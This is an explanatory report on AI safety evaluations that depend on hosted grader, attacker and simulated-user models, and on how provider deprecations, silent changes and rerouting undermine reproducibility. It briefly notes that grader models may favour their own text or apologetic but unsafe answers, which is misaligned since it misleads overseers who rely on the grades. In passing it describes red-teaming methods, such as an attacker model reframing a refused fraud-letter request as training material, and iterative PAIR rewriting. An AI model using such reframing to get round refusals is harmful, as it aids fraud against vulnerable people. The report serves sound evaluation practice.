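# Safety evaluations that depend on hosted AI models: fixing versions, losing them and replacing them

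## How safety evaluations use models hosted by other companies

A safety evaluation tests how an AI model behaves when something could go wrong, such as when a person asks for help with a crime or a confused user is about to act on bad advice. AI companies, government institutes and university researchers run these tests and use the results to support claims like "this model refuses most requests for help with fraud". The models tested are large language models, which produce text in reply to a text prompt. Much of the testing is now automatic, with a program sending the test prompts and other language models grading the answers. The grading models often belong to outside companies, which run them on their own computers and sell access over the internet. The evaluator pays for each request and does not get a copy of the model.

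A safety result of this kind rests partly on a product that somebody else can change, restrict or withdraw.

### From test prompts to a rate

An evaluation is automated if no person directly judges whether each answer is right, according to *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a body that joins nine countries and the European Union. Suppose an evaluator wants to know how often a new assistant refuses to help with fraud. The evaluator writes 200 requests for such help, sends each one to the assistant and stores the answers. A program then sends each answer, with the original request and grading instructions, to a second model, which labels it "refused" or "complied". If 150 answers are labelled "refused", the refusal rate is 150/200, or 75%.

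Security researchers more often report the share of prompts that get through. Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *HarmBench*, a standard collection of harmful requests with code for testing models on them, define this attack success rate (ASR). Slightly simplified, it is

ASR = (1/N) × Σ c(f(xᵢ), y)

where xᵢ is one of N test prompts, f(xᵢ) is the tested model's answer to it, y is the harmful behaviour the evaluator is looking for, and c is a classifier that gives 1 if the answer shows that behaviour and 0 if it does not. Only f is the model under test. The classifier c comes from somewhere else, and in many evaluations so do the prompts. Put in a different c and the rate can move, though f has produced exactly the same answers.

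The *Scoring Policy* for Inspect, the open-source evaluation software from the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), counts a grader model as part of the measuring instrument and separates failures of the instrument from failures of the tested model. An answer in the wrong format counts against the tested model. If the grader's own reply contains no readable grade, Inspect's built-in graders mark the item "unscored" and leave it out of the denominator. If the grader in the fraud example returned an apology instead of a label for the 20 worst answers, all of them cases of compliance, the refusal rate would rise from 75% to 150/180, or about 83%. The assistant would look safer even though it hadn't changed.

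### Grader, attacker and simulated user

A helper model is any model that an evaluator uses to run the test, not the model being tested. Helper models do three jobs.

A grader, which papers often call a judge, scores or labels another model's output. For example, a tester might ask a model for a letter that tricks pensioners into paying a fake tax bill. The model replies, "I cannot write that letter," but then lists the phrases that make real tax letters convincing. A program that searches for "I cannot" would count this as a refusal, while a grader with decent instructions can label it as partial help. Not every grader is a hosted model. *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* (Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues, 2025) reports that some research groups trained their own classifiers, some used models already adapted for grading, and others gave written instructions to a general model such as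 GPT or Llama.

An attacker model writes prompts meant to draw unsafe behaviour from the tested model. For example, if the tested model refuses the plain request for the tax letter, the attacker model receives the goal and the refusal, and might write a new prompt that asks for the letter as a sample for a bank's fraud-awareness course. If that fails too, it tries another approach. Companies have long employed people to do this work, known as "red teaming", but Mazeika and colleagues argue that people alone cannot cover the range of situations that arise when a model is widely used.

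A simulated user plays the human side of a conversation, usually without trying to provoke the assistant. An evaluator might instruct one to play a retired man who asks how to move his savings to a new account and mentions only in his third message that a caller "from the bank" told him to do it. The evaluator then checks whether the assistant notices and warns him. A fixed script would not work here, because the assistant may ask a question that the script does not answer. *Designing Reliable LLM-as-a-Judge Measurement Systems for Multi-Turn Business Agents* (2026) argues against replaying old conversations for this reason, since a stored reply such as "yes" or "that one" makes no sense once the tested system asks something different. Human role-players would react sensibly, but they are slow and expensive, and they differ from one another.

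An evaluation can use several models besides the ones it tests. *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues, 2026) paired ten tested models with simulated teenagers and adults in 48,540 six-turn conversations, then used a judge model to score the transcripts.

One helper model can serve as both simulated user and attacker. Petri is an open-source testing tool launched in October 2025 by Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. Its "auditor" model plays the user while probing for bad behaviour. According to Meridian Labs' *Petri Concepts*, the auditor starts from a short scenario, writes the tested model's background instructions and the user's messages, and makes up the results of any software tools the tested model tries to use. It can also return to an earlier point in the conversation and try a different approach. A separate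 judge model then scores the finished transcript from 1 to 10 on each trait of interest. It scores the auditor's work too, because a badly staged scenario is weak evidence about the tested model. Anthropic has used Petri in its alignment assessment of every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5. These assessments test for tendencies such as deception. The safety evidence for some of the most widely used AI systems therefore depends partly on helper models, and an outsider who wants to check that evidence needs to know which ones were used.

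Evaluators use hosted models for these tasks mainly to save money. Beyer and colleagues attribute the spread of automatic grading to the prohibitive cost of human annotators. OpenAI's *GPT-4.1* page lists prices of $2 per million tokens sent and $8 per million received (a token is a piece of text, often a short word). If each grading request in the fraud example takes 1,000 tokens in and 100 out, grading all 200 answers costs 56 cents. Attacks can produce many more answers to grade. PAIR, a method in which an attacker model keeps rewriting a request until it works, needs up to 60 outputs each from the attacker, the tested model and the grader for every starting request, so 200 requests can produce as many as 12,000 answers. The hosted grader would grade them for about $34, while a person taking one minute per answer would need 200 hours.

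Hosted models also speed up evaluations, because a provider can handle many requests at once. UK AISI describes its question-and-answer tests, where software can do most of the grading, as its broadest and fastest tool. Evaluators also use hosted models for their ability. Deciding whether a technical answer would really help a criminal can take a capable model, and many of the most capable ones are available only through their makers' services. An evaluator with a suitable open-weight model, one whose weights (the numbers that training produces) anyone can download, could instead run it on rented or owned hardware, but would have to pay for and maintain that hardware.

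### What a model name fixes

Nearly all the vocabulary that an evaluator needs for hosted models hangs on names like gpt-4.1-2025-04-14.

The name gpt-4.1-2025-04-14 refers to a snapshot, a dated version of a model that the provider offers as fixed. The shorter name gpt-4.1 is an alias. OpenAI currently points it to the April 2025 snapshot, but a provider may point an alias to a newer snapshot at any time. Pinning means writing the exact snapshot name into the evaluation's code instead of the alias or, for an open-weight model, naming the exact file of weights. OpenAI's *Prompt engineering* guide recommends pinning because snapshots from the same family can give different results.

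An endpoint is the address and model name that a program uses to send requests to a particular provider. More than one endpoint can serve the same snapshot. Microsoft lists version 2025-04-14 of *gpt-4.1* on its own cloud service, so an evaluator who records only "GPT-4.1, April 2025" hasn't recorded which company served the model. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science wants evaluators to record the provider because, it says, different providers may serve the same underlying model with materially different capabilities.

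The last two terms are deprecation, which is the provider's announcement that it will withdraw a model, and shutdown, which is the date after which requests to the model fail. Between the two, the model works as before. OpenAI has already deprecated gpt-4.1-2025-04-14, the version in the guide's example, and plans to shut it down in January 2027. Evaluators who used that version as a grader, attacker or simulated user now have to replace it.

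### Disappearance and silent change

Pinning a model version prevents an evaluation from accidentally switching models when a provider moves an alias to a new snapshot. It doesn't solve two larger problems, which require different work.

When a helper model is shut down, evaluators usually get notice, and the failure is hard to miss because their requests return errors. The loss makes it harder to compare assistants and check earlier grades. For example, an evaluator who has graded five assistants with one snapshot over two years cannot use it to grade a sixth after the shutdown, or prompt it to explain why it labelled a disputed answer as it did. Evaluators have the same problem if a provider restricts a model and they lose access.

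The model behind a name can also change while the name stays the same. If the provider does not announce the change, it is a silent change. It need not involve new training. A provider might compress the weights to save computing power, or alter the software that runs them. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science warns that such changes can alter a model's behaviour in ways that overall scores do not easily reveal. The evaluation still runs without an error message and produces a score. If that score has changed since last year, readers are likely to conclude that the new assistant is safer or less safe than the old one, when the grader may have become stricter.

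Changing a model without notice seems worse than removing it for anyone who relies on the result, because an evaluator who gets an error message after a removal at least knows there is something to fix. Removal is more likely, though, since a provider may never change a model without notice but will probably stop offering it eventually.

### Re-analysis, re-scoring and re-running

The damage from either problem depends on what the evaluator kept and on what someone now wants to do with the old evaluation, since repeating it can mean three different things.

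Re-analysis uses only the stored grades, so no model has to be running. For example, the evaluator could use the 200 labels from the fraud test to calculate a margin of error around the 75%, or separate rates for tax fraud and romance fraud. This is often worth doing because, according to NIST, the US standards institute, common ways of analysing benchmark results can rest on unstated assumptions or misjudge the uncertainty. But re-analysis does not correct the labels, so if the grader mistook partial help for refusal, the new figure will contain the same mistake.

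In re-scoring, the evaluator grades the stored answers again, with the same grader or another one, without running the tested model. Inspect has a command for this. According to UK AISI's *Scoring Workflow*, the command saves most of the time and expense by skipping the generation of answers, and by default it adds the new scores to the log file alongside the old ones. According to UK AISI's *inspect score* reference, the command uses the model endpoint recorded in the log unless the evaluator specifies another, so the evaluator has to name a substitute if that endpoint has shut down.

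Re-running an evaluation produces new answers and requires the tested model, every helper model and the original settings. The new answers will still not match the originals word for word, because hosted models can vary between requests even at the setting meant to remove randomness. A re-run can show whether the rate is about the same.

The kind of check a safety claim needs depends on what the person asking doubts. If they doubt only the arithmetic behind an old result, re-analysis is enough. If they doubt the labels, the evaluator has to go back to the answers and either re-score them or have people read a sample.

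Comparing a new assistant with an old one is more demanding, because the new assistant has to produce fresh answers and the same grader has to score both sets. If different graders score them, the comparison mixes differences between the assistants with differences between the graders. If the old grader is gone, the evaluator can grade both sets with a new one, provided someone stored the old assistant's answers and not just its score. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science tells evaluators to keep two sets of logs for every run, one for the tested model and one for the grader.

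Replacing a hosted model is harder when it plays the user in a conversation. In the test with the retired man, the simulated user wrote half of the stored transcript. A new grader can score that transcript, but the evaluator cannot learn from it what the assistant would have done if a different simulated user had mentioned the caller sooner or not at all. To compare the old and new assistants with the same new simulated user, the evaluator must rerun the test with both.

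Reviewers can ask for any of this, whether they are a journal's referees, a company's safety board or a regulator. For example, the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires model evaluations to be reproducible. An evaluator can calculate the margin of error from the stored grades in an afternoon. Checking whether another grader would agree means re-scoring the answers, which is easy if they were saved. But finding out whether a stronger attacker would have succeeded requires re-running the evaluation, which is possible only while the tested model is still available.

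## Listing the outside models and their shutdown dates

How long an evaluator can check an old result depends on which outside models produced it and when each will be shut down. Providers publish most of the shutdown dates. Identifying the models often takes longer, because an evaluation can depend on a model that nobody on the team chose.

### Finding the models

The evaluator first searches the code that runs the evaluation for every request to an outside service, and records each model's name and what it is used for. The search also has to cover imported software packages, since a package can use a helper model that the user never named.

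*AgentHarm* (Andriushchenko, Souly and colleagues, 2024) contains 110 harmful tasks for AI agents, which are models that use software tools to complete a job in several steps. Versions that leave out details or add hints bring the total to 440. One task tells the agent to find someone on the dark web who makes fake passports and email them an order. The tools are simulated, so nobody receives the email. Ordinary code checks whether the agent used all the right tools, used them in the right order and wrote to the right address. A grader model, GPT-4o by default, checks whether the email asks for a passport in the given name.

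GPT-4o also reads all of the agent's messages and labels whether the agent refused, so AgentHarm's two main figures depend on the model to different degrees. Without a grader, an evaluator could still run three of the four checks on the passport task but could not calculate a refusal rate. The degree of dependence is worth recording next to the model's name because it determines how much work replacing the model will take.

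Reading a paper's description of its grader can't replace reading the code. *Differential Harm Propensity in Personalized LLM Agents* (March 2026), which examines how agents respond to users who disclose a mental health condition, used AgentHarm with its default grader. It describes the grader as taking the agent's output and a rubric and returning a score from 0 to 1. A reader would conclude that GPT-4o produced the whole harm score, but Andriushchenko and colleagues wrote most of AgentHarm's checks as fixed rules. The study came out 17 months after AgentHarm, so a default grader can stay in use for a long time.

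After searching the code, an evaluator can check the configuration files, stored results and bills. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* page describes a usage export that breaks requests down by model and by API key, the password that a program sends with each request. If every evaluation has its own key, the export shows which Anthropic models each one called, including any that the code search missed.

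Stored results can show which version did the grading. The Stanford AIMS Lab data for h4rm3l, a project on prompts that disguise harmful requests, include the grader's full name, gpt-4-turbo-2024-04-09, beside its label and reasons. Andriushchenko and colleagues list only "GPT-4o" in their settings. When they published in October 2024, GPT-4o had two dated snapshots, one from May and one from August, and OpenAI has set different shutdown dates for them.

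For a run of AgentHarm with its default settings, the entry on the list might read: "GPT-4o; grader; called through OpenAI; no snapshot recorded; decides some harm checks and every refusal label; shuts down on 14 January 2027; date checked on 5 December 2026." The entry includes the day the date was checked because shutdown dates change, as OpenAI's page shows.

### Dependence that a code search misses

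Some helper models are used only before the evaluation runs, so their names may not appear in the code. Others appear there under a name the evaluator invented.

Fine-tuned graders are the most exposed to shutdowns. Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on chosen examples, and when that model belongs to a provider, the new version usually stays on the provider's computers. TruthfulQA, a 2021 test of whether models repeat common falsehoods, has a fine-tuned GPT-3 grader called GPT-judge. *Model Retirement Creates Reproducibility Risk in Biomedical AI Publications* (Wolfrath, Conroy and colleagues, 2026), a study of medical papers, lists January 2024 as GPT-3's shutdown date.

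OpenAI now shuts down fine-tuned versions on the same schedule as the models underneath them. If an evaluator fine-tuned GPT-4.1 mini on 2,000 human-labelled answers to recognise partial help with fraud, that grader will stop working when GPT-4.1 mini shuts down on 14 January 2027. The evaluator won't be able to repeat the training on a newer OpenAI model after that, because OpenAI is also closing its self-serve fine-tuning. OpenAI stopped accepting new fine-tuning customers in May 2026, and the remaining customers lose the ability to start new training on 6 January 2027. The labelled answers will then be useful only for training a model somewhere else.

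An open-weight grader may have been trained on labels from a hosted model. For example, an evaluator might ask GPT-4o to label 5,000 answers and train a small open-weight model to imitate the labels. The small grader will still run after GPT-4o is shut down. But if GPT-4o mislabeled partial help as refusal, the small grader has probably learned the same mistake. And if next year's assistants phrase their refusals in a way the grader misclassifies, the evaluator won't be able to get 500 more labels from GPT-4o. The list should include the model that supplied the labels and mark it as unnecessary for running the evaluation but necessary for extending it in the same way.

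Rubrics written by a hosted model need a similar entry. Old tasks keep their rubrics after the model is shut down, but new tasks will need rubrics from a different author, who may be stricter, and that would make comparisons between old and new tasks doubtful. AgentHarm mostly avoids this problem. It reports that language models produced unrealistic tasks, so people wrote all the tasks and rubrics. Models supplied only some of the long material that the imitation tools return, such as web pages and articles.

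Providers may also store parts of the evaluation. OpenAI let customers keep reusable prompts on its servers and scheduled that service to close on 30 November 2026, along with its Evals product for running and grading tests. An evaluator whose grading instructions were stored only there had to copy them out, even if the grading model was still available. Services that return only a score, such as the Perspective API, also belong on the list. Perspective is a widely used toxicity grader and is due to close at the end of 2026.

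These are the graders named so far, with their status on 5 December 2026:

| Evaluation | What the grader does | Name on record | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentHarm, by Andriushchenko and colleagues | Decides narrow points in the harm score; labels refusals | GPT-4o, no snapshot | May 2024 snapshot closed on 23 October 2026; August 2024 snapshot closes on 14 January 2027 |
| *Differential Harm Propensity in Personalized LLM Agents* | Same, with AgentHarm's default setting | GPT-4o, no snapshot | Same, and a November 2024 snapshot also closes on 14 January 2027 |
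| h4rm3l, from the Stanford AIMS Lab | Labels answers to disguised harmful prompts | gpt-4-turbo-2024-04-09 | Closed on 23 October 2026 |
| TruthfulQA | Labels answers as true or false | GPT-judge, a fine-tuned GPT-3 | Base model closed in January 2024 |

A user who starts any of these evaluations today with the original grader has six weeks at most.

### Looking up the dates

OpenAI lists its shutdown dates on its *Deprecations* page. According to the August version, GPT-4, GPT-4 Turbo, the first GPT-4o snapshot, o1, o3-mini and o4-mini were due to shut down on 23 October 2026, GPT-5 and o3 on 11 December, and GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and their "mini" versions on 14 January 2027. By then, evaluators who built graders on OpenAI's general models between 2023 and the summer of 2025 will have lost practically all of those models. GPT-5.1, released in November 2025, is due to shut down on 1 April 2027.

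OpenAI promises at least six months' notice before shutting down generally available models, unless safety or compliance concerns require a faster timeline. It gave six months for GPT-5 and o3, but only 92 days for the GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 snapshots, which it deprecated on 14 October 2026. GPT-5.1, deprecated two weeks earlier, got six months. OpenAI allows itself three months for specialised variants, such as coding models, but the GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 snapshots don't obviously fit that description, and OpenAI doesn't explain the difference on its page. Evaluators should therefore plan for three months' notice. OpenAI says some developers may be able to keep using a model after its shutdown by arranging dedicated capacity through its sales team.

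Evaluators can automate some of the checking because OpenAI's list of available models has an optional `shutdown_date` field. A script could look up every helper model before each run and stop if one will shut down within 90 days. An empty field is only weak evidence that a model will stay available, since GPT-4o's would presumably have been empty until the middle of October.

Searching the announcements for a model's exact name can fail, as users pointed out in *Deprecation notice*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum about the company's April 2026 email. The email listed the alias gpt-4-turbo but not the snapshot behind it, gpt-4-turbo-2024-04-09. Someone using h4rm3l's grader who searched the email for the snapshot name in their data would have found nothing and might have concluded that the grader was not due to shut down. The email also announced an October shutdown for gpt-4-1106-preview,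 which had already shut down in March. By August, OpenAI's page included the missing snapshot name but still gave both dates for gpt-4-1106-preview.

Shutdown dates can also move later. In August OpenAI's page listed one of its speech models as shut down in July, but the November version lists the same snapshot as deprecated, with a shutdown in January 2027. OpenAI also changed its recommended replacement for GPT-5, from gpt-5.6-sol in August to gpt-6.1-sol by November, so two teams that followed the advice three months apart would have ended up with different graders. Saving a dated copy of the page along with the list lets people work out later why someone chose a particular replacement.

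Anthropic promises at least 60 days' notice before retiring publicly released models. It gave 60 to 62 days in each of the six retirement notices it issued between December 2025 and November 2026. Before that it sometimes gave longer, including about six months for Claude 3 Opus. Claude Sonnet 4.5 shut down on 30 November 2026, and Claude Opus 4.5 will shut down on 22 January 2027.

Anthropic gives a "not sooner than" retirement date for models it hasn't deprecated, typically a year after release. It may keep a model running after that date. Claude Haiku 4.5 passed its date on 15 October 2026 and is still active, but Anthropic could announce its retirement any day and shut it down 60 days later. The evaluator should list its shutdown date as "60 days from any announcement" rather than leave it blank.

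Both companies email only customers who are actively using the model (in Anthropic's case, on its own Claude API). An evaluator who runs a benchmark twice a year could easily receive no email, and should check the pages on a fixed schedule.

Google announces shutdown dates case by case in the release notes for the Gemini API, its service for developers, and the notice varies widely. In 2026, Gemini 2.0 Flash got 103 days' notice and Gemini 3 Pro Preview got 11. OpenAI warns that it may withdraw preview models with about two weeks' notice, so preview models from either company are a poor choice for a long-lived grader.

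How a provider handles requests after withdrawing a model matters even more than the notice it gives. At Anthropic, requests to a retired model fail with an error. Google has started routing requests for some deprecated models to newer ones. On 8 October 2026, it deprecated Gemini 3.7 Flash, eight weeks after releasing it, and began automatically sending requests for that model to Gemini 3.8 Flash. Requests for Gemini 3.5 Flash now go to Gemini 3.6 Flash. An evaluation that uses gemini-3.7-flash as its grader will therefore keep producing grades under the old name, but they will come from a different model. Google announced the change, but an evaluator who doesn't read the release notes will see no error and may see a different refusal rate.

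Automatic routing can affect even the most expensive models. Google released Gemini 4 Argon on 13 October 2026 as its most capable model. Seven weeks later, Google said it would route Argon requests automatically too, according to Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes*, which republishes companies' announcements.

Google also restricted the Gemini 2.5 models without deprecating them, limiting them from 18 September 2026 to customers who had used them before. A team that already had a Gemini 2.5 grader could keep using it, but an outside reviewer with a new account could not use the model to check the team's work. Shutdown dates alone would not show this restriction, so the list also needs to note who has access to each model.

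The same model can have different shutdown dates at different companies. Anthropic's dates cover its own service and certain cloud platforms that it operates, including Microsoft Foundry. Amazon sets its own dates for Bedrock, and Google does the same for the version of its cloud service that it manages. OpenAI's dates apply to its own service, so someone who uses GPT-4o through Microsoft has to look up Microsoft's date. Dates can differ even between two services from one company. In *Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite retirement date*, a question on Google's developer forum, a customer reports that one Google page listed no shutdown date for the model while another gave 20 October 2026. What happens after shutdown may also differ between services. On Google Cloud, a request for a retired model typically returns an error.

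Companies that host other developers' models can give even less notice. DigitalOcean emails its users 14 days before it retires a model, although it may adjust this period for models from companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic.

| Provider | Notice it promises | Recent example | Requests after withdrawal |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 6 months for general models, 3 for specialised variants, possibly 2 weeks for previews | GPT-5: 6 months; GPT-4o: 3 months | Refused on the standard service |
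| Anthropic | 60 days | Claude Sonnet 4.5: 61 days | Fail with an error |
| Google, Gemini API | Set case by case | Gemini 2.0 Flash: 103 days; Gemini 3 Pro Preview: 11 days | May go to a newer model |
| DigitalOcean | 14 days | | Fail with an error |

Evaluators who use several providers have to plan around the shortest notice that any of them gives before shutting down a model. For example, an evaluator with an OpenAI grader and an attacker model on DigitalOcean has to be ready to replace part of the test within two weeks.

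Providers can withdraw settings as well as models. Evaluators often set a grader's temperature, which controls how random its answers are, to zero. Anthropic removed that setting from the version of its interface dated 21 October 2026, and a request that includes it now returns an error. Google deprecated the same setting in July. The list should include any setting the evaluation relies on.

### How often published work is affected

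Researchers have measured the effects of model shutdowns on research in medicine and software engineering. None of the studies below sampled safety evaluations, so they can't show how often those are affected, though many of the same models are used in both.

Wolfrath and colleagues searched PubMed for papers from January 2022 to March 2026 that applied a named language model to a biomedical task. They kept only the 50 most common models, which left 8,931 mentions in 5,242 papers. In about 42% of the mentions, the model was already retired when the paper came out or was due to be retired within two years. The median gap between publication and retirement was 538 days, or about 18 months.

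Slow publishing explains part of this. Of the 172 papers that named Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a third appeared after Anthropic had retired it, so their readers could never repeat the work as described. Only 2.9% of all mentions were of models already retired at publication. Far more often, the model was shut down after the paper appeared.

The 42% is now too low. When Wolfrath and colleagues collected their dates in July 2026, OpenAI had not announced a shutdown for GPT-4o, so they counted it as having no end date. GPT-4o accounts for 1,318 of the mentions. If all of those papers came out less than two years before the January 2027 shutdown, the share would rise to about 56%. The true figure is lower, because GPT-4o came out in May 2024 and some of the papers must have appeared that year, more than two years before the shutdown.

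The study also used a helper model, GPT-4o-2024-08-06 on Microsoft's cloud service, to extract model names from 61,077 abstracts. Two people checked 50 of the results and found an average accuracy of 96.2%. OpenAI is shutting down that snapshot in January, so anyone who wants to extend the count to 2027 with the same method will depend on how long Microsoft keeps it available.

Papers that only use a model also differ from evaluations that grade with one. If a paper reports how well GPT-4 answered a set of medical questions, losing GPT-4 stops others from repeating that one paper. Losing a grader affects every later test on its benchmark, so a 42% rate among benchmarks would probably do more harm than a 42% rate among individual papers.

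Models can disappear from a hosting service much faster. In *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?*, Sarkar (2026) used one commercial service to test whether open-weight models gave the same analysis of a prompt when asked repeatedly. The measurements ran from 30 May to 11 June 2026. When Sarkar requested all fifteen models named in the study on 17 August, ten were no longer available, including four of the eight in the main ranking. The service had withdrawn them in two batches, the second five weeks after the measurements ended.

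Anyone with a copy of the weights can still run these models, which nobody outside OpenAI can do with GPT-4. But a fresh copy may not behave like the original, because Sarkar could request a model only by name and could not prove which weights the service had used.

Because of the withdrawals, Sarkar also could not explain one of the study's own mistakes. An earlier version had reported that models from two Chinese companies, DeepSeek and Zhipu, were inaccessible for the task. Sarkar later suspected a 60-second time limit in the study's software, which would have recorded a slow answer as a failed connection. By then the DeepSeek model was no longer available, so Sarkar could not test this directly and retracted the claim. Other parts of the study remained usable because Sarkar had saved 293 raw outputs and could reanalyse them.

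Withdrawn models are one of several obstacles to reproducing software engineering research. *Reflections on the Reproducibility of Commercial LLM Performance in Empirical Software Engineering* (Angermeir, Amougou and colleagues, 2025) examined 85 papers from two leading conferences held in 2024. Only 18 both used OpenAI models and supplied code and data that looked complete. The researchers got five of the 18 to run but could not fully reproduce the results of any. They list withdrawn models as an obstacle in five of the 18 papers, missing files in six, and unspecified versions of other software in six.

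Ten of the 18 did not give the exact model version in their code. In one of them, a study of translating programs between languages, GPT-4 had reportedly translated 79.9% of the Python programs correctly. Angermeir and colleagues had to guess the version and got between 46% and 55%. They can't tell how much of the gap comes from using a different snapshot, because the original snapshot wasn't recorded. They did not find papers that named a version easier to reproduce, although five runnable studies are too few to settle the question.

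The record-keeping isn't improving. *Large Language Models for Software Engineering* (Siddiq, Islam-Gomes and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 640 papers and found missing or vague version information in 32% of them, and in 41% of those from 2025. These figures cover datasets and ordinary software as well as models, so the share with a vague model name must be lower. Reviewers can't rely on the badges that conferences award to papers whose code and data meet certain standards, because 17 of the 34 badged papers from 2025 had version problems.

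## Choosing between hosted models, open-weight models and people

An evaluator whose grader shuts down in January can move to another hosted model, but will probably have to move again in a year or two. The other choices are to run an open-weight model, pay a hosting company to run one, combine graders from several providers, or have people grade the answers. Researchers have compared these options mainly for graders, and much less for attacker models and simulated users.

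### Whether hosted graders are more accurate

The biggest commercial models probably do judge some technical questions best. In ordinary safety grading the advantage is harder to find.

*Safer or Luckier?* (Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant, 2025) tested 11 graders, including hosted models from OpenAI and Anthropic and open-weight models such as Llama 3. Safety annotators wrote 576 prompts on subjects such as self-harm, misinformation and toxic language. Several models answered the prompts, and people chose the safer answer in each of 2,303 pairs. When the graders judged the same pairs, Llama 3 70B agreed with the people 71% of the time, Claude 3 Sonnet 70% and GPT-4o 68%. These small differences give no reason to prefer a hosted model. All 11 graders agreed with the people less often on self-harm, where none reached 60%. Some of the disagreement may come from the instructions, since the annotators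 had detailed training and the graders had a short prompt with two examples.

These models are old, so the percentages are a poor guide to today's graders. It is more useful to know which models are still available. OpenAI has shut down two of its three models from the study and will shut down the third in January, while anyone can still download Llama 3 70B and repeat its part of the test.

Agreement with people is also an incomplete measure of a grader's quality. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant showed each grader an unsafe answer, such as a list of tweets promoting a conspiracy theory, next to the same answer with an apology and a refusal added at the front. The two are equally unsafe, so the right verdict is a tie. With GPT-4 Turbo as the grader, the apologetic copy's win rate exceeded its loss rate by 97 percentage points. For Llama 3 70B, the grader that agreed with people most, the gap was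 66 points. Command R Plus was almost unaffected, although it agreed with people only 62% of the time. Both researchers work at Cohere, which makes Command R Plus, so it would be good for someone outside the company to repeat that result.

The effect was smaller when the graders compared answers from two different models, which is closer to normal use. Adding apologies to one model's answers moved its win rate by up to 15 points, and swapping the order of the answers moved it by up to 29. An assistant that apologises a lot could look safer than a blunter one that gives fraudsters the same help.

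### What else a vendor controls

A hosted grader can become unusable long before its shutdown date. *Claude API Controversy* (Crouse, 2025) reports that Anthropic announced on 1 August 2025 that it had revoked OpenAI's access to Claude. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic blocks OpenAI from accessing Claude models over alleged contract breach*, Anthropic's commercial terms forbid customers from using its models to develop competing products, and Anthropic objected that OpenAI's staff had used its coding tool while preparing GPT-5. OpenAI had also been comparing Claude with its own models on topics such as self-harm and defamation. Anthropic said it would still allow access for benchmarking and safety evaluations.

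That exception covers most of what an evaluator does, but it is less clear how far it applies to a company that builds its own assistant. Suppose the company uses Claude to grade refusals, publishes the refusal rate, and also uses the grades to decide which version of the assistant to release. The same requests then serve both safety evaluation and product development. Such a company should get Anthropic's written permission before it relies on the grader for two years of results.

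A hosted model used as a safety grader has to receive the tested model's worst answers, and the provider's automatic checks may mistake this for misuse. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (Schwinn et al., 2026) excluded hosted models partly because submitting harmful text for grading frequently led to account suspensions. If a suspension interrupts a run, the ungraded answers may well be the most harmful ones, so the evaluator can't assume that the graded answers represent the whole set.

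The models available can also differ between customers. OpenAI will shut down gpt-5.5-cyber-preview on 1 February 2027 and recommends replacing it with "the most capable cyber model available to you". Two teams that used it as an attacker may follow this advice and end up with different models.

Sometimes a vendor keeps a model available but closes the software used to test it. OpenAI announced on 3 June 2026 that it would close Evals, its testing product. Existing evaluations became read-only on 31 October, and the dashboard, API and graders were due to shut down on 30 November. Customers who wanted to run the old and new set-ups side by side therefore probably had five months to do so, although the shutdown was six months after the announcement.

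OpenAI recommends Promptfoo, an open-source testing tool, as the replacement. In its migration guide, OpenAI (2026) describes rebuilding each evaluation by hand and warns that scores based on text similarity may differ. It also tells customers to validate any rebuilt model grader before relying on it. In a second forum thread called *Deprecation notice*, this one about Evals, a customer who wanted to export a runnable test found only a file of past results. Another user explained that such a file contains too little information to rebuild the test.

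The closure also affected graders from other companies. OpenAI's *Evaluate external models* describes how customers could use third-party models through Evals without a separate API key. Anyone who relied on this now needs an account with each of those companies and has to accept its terms of use.

*OpenAI Evals Shutdown* (Gonzales, 2026) points out that a test that never ran can be harder to notice than one that failed. For example, a company's release script might get the refusal rate from Evals and block the new assistant if the rate is below 70%. If Evals returns nothing and the programmer did not plan for that, the script may allow the release. The company can guard against this by making the script stop unless it has received all 200 grades.

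OpenAI (2026) announced in March that it was buying the company behind Promptfoo, so evaluators who move to Promptfoo and compare OpenAI's models with rivals will still be using a tool that OpenAI owns. Promptfoo says it will maintain the open-source tool and keep supporting many providers. Evaluators can also save a copy of the current code, which they could not do with Evals.

Vendors also set the price, and a forced replacement can change it a lot. At the prices that ChangeRadar's *OpenAI* recorded in August 2026, grading the 200 answers in the fraud example would cost 56 cents with GPT-4.1, $1.60 with GPT-5.5 and 24 cents with GPT-5.4 mini. Grading the 12,000 answers of a large attack run would cost about $96 with GPT-5.5 and about $14 with GPT-5.4 mini. A funded team could afford any of these sums, but they add up for a student who repeats the run every week. A grader that writes out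 its reasoning before giving a label would cost more.

The last problem is that a provider's model may favour that provider's other models when grading them. Earlier research found that models can recognise their own text and favour it. Singh, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, therefore never let a grader mark answers from the model it was built on. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant used GPT-4o to compare answers from GPT-3.5 Turbo with a rival's, and they list this overlap among the study's limitations. An evaluator can avoid the problem by using a grader from a different company, if that company's terms allow it.

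### Running an open-weight grader

A saved open-weight model solves most of these problems. Nobody can withdraw the file, suspend the account or raise the price. The evaluator also has to save the settings, because the same weights can behave differently under different settings.

In *Position*, the published version of their paper on unreliable safety evaluations, Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2026) show that an attack's success rate can depend on how the model is set up. They used the same method to attack Llama 3.1 8B under several reasonable set-ups. In one, the attack succeeded on 77% of requests. Storing the weights at lower numerical precision, which saves memory, lowered this to 71%, while using a different chat template (the formatting that separates the user's words from the model's) raised it to 85%. Llama was the model being tested, but anyone running a grader has to make the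 same choices and should save them with the model file.

Paying a hosting company to run an open-weight model saves the evaluator from buying hardware, but the company chooses the settings and may change them without telling anyone. It may also drop the model, as happened to ten of Sarkar's fifteen models within about ten weeks. Unlike with an ordinary hosted model, the evaluator can move the same weights to another host or run them in-house, if the evaluator saved the exact file from the start and checked that the host's answers match it.

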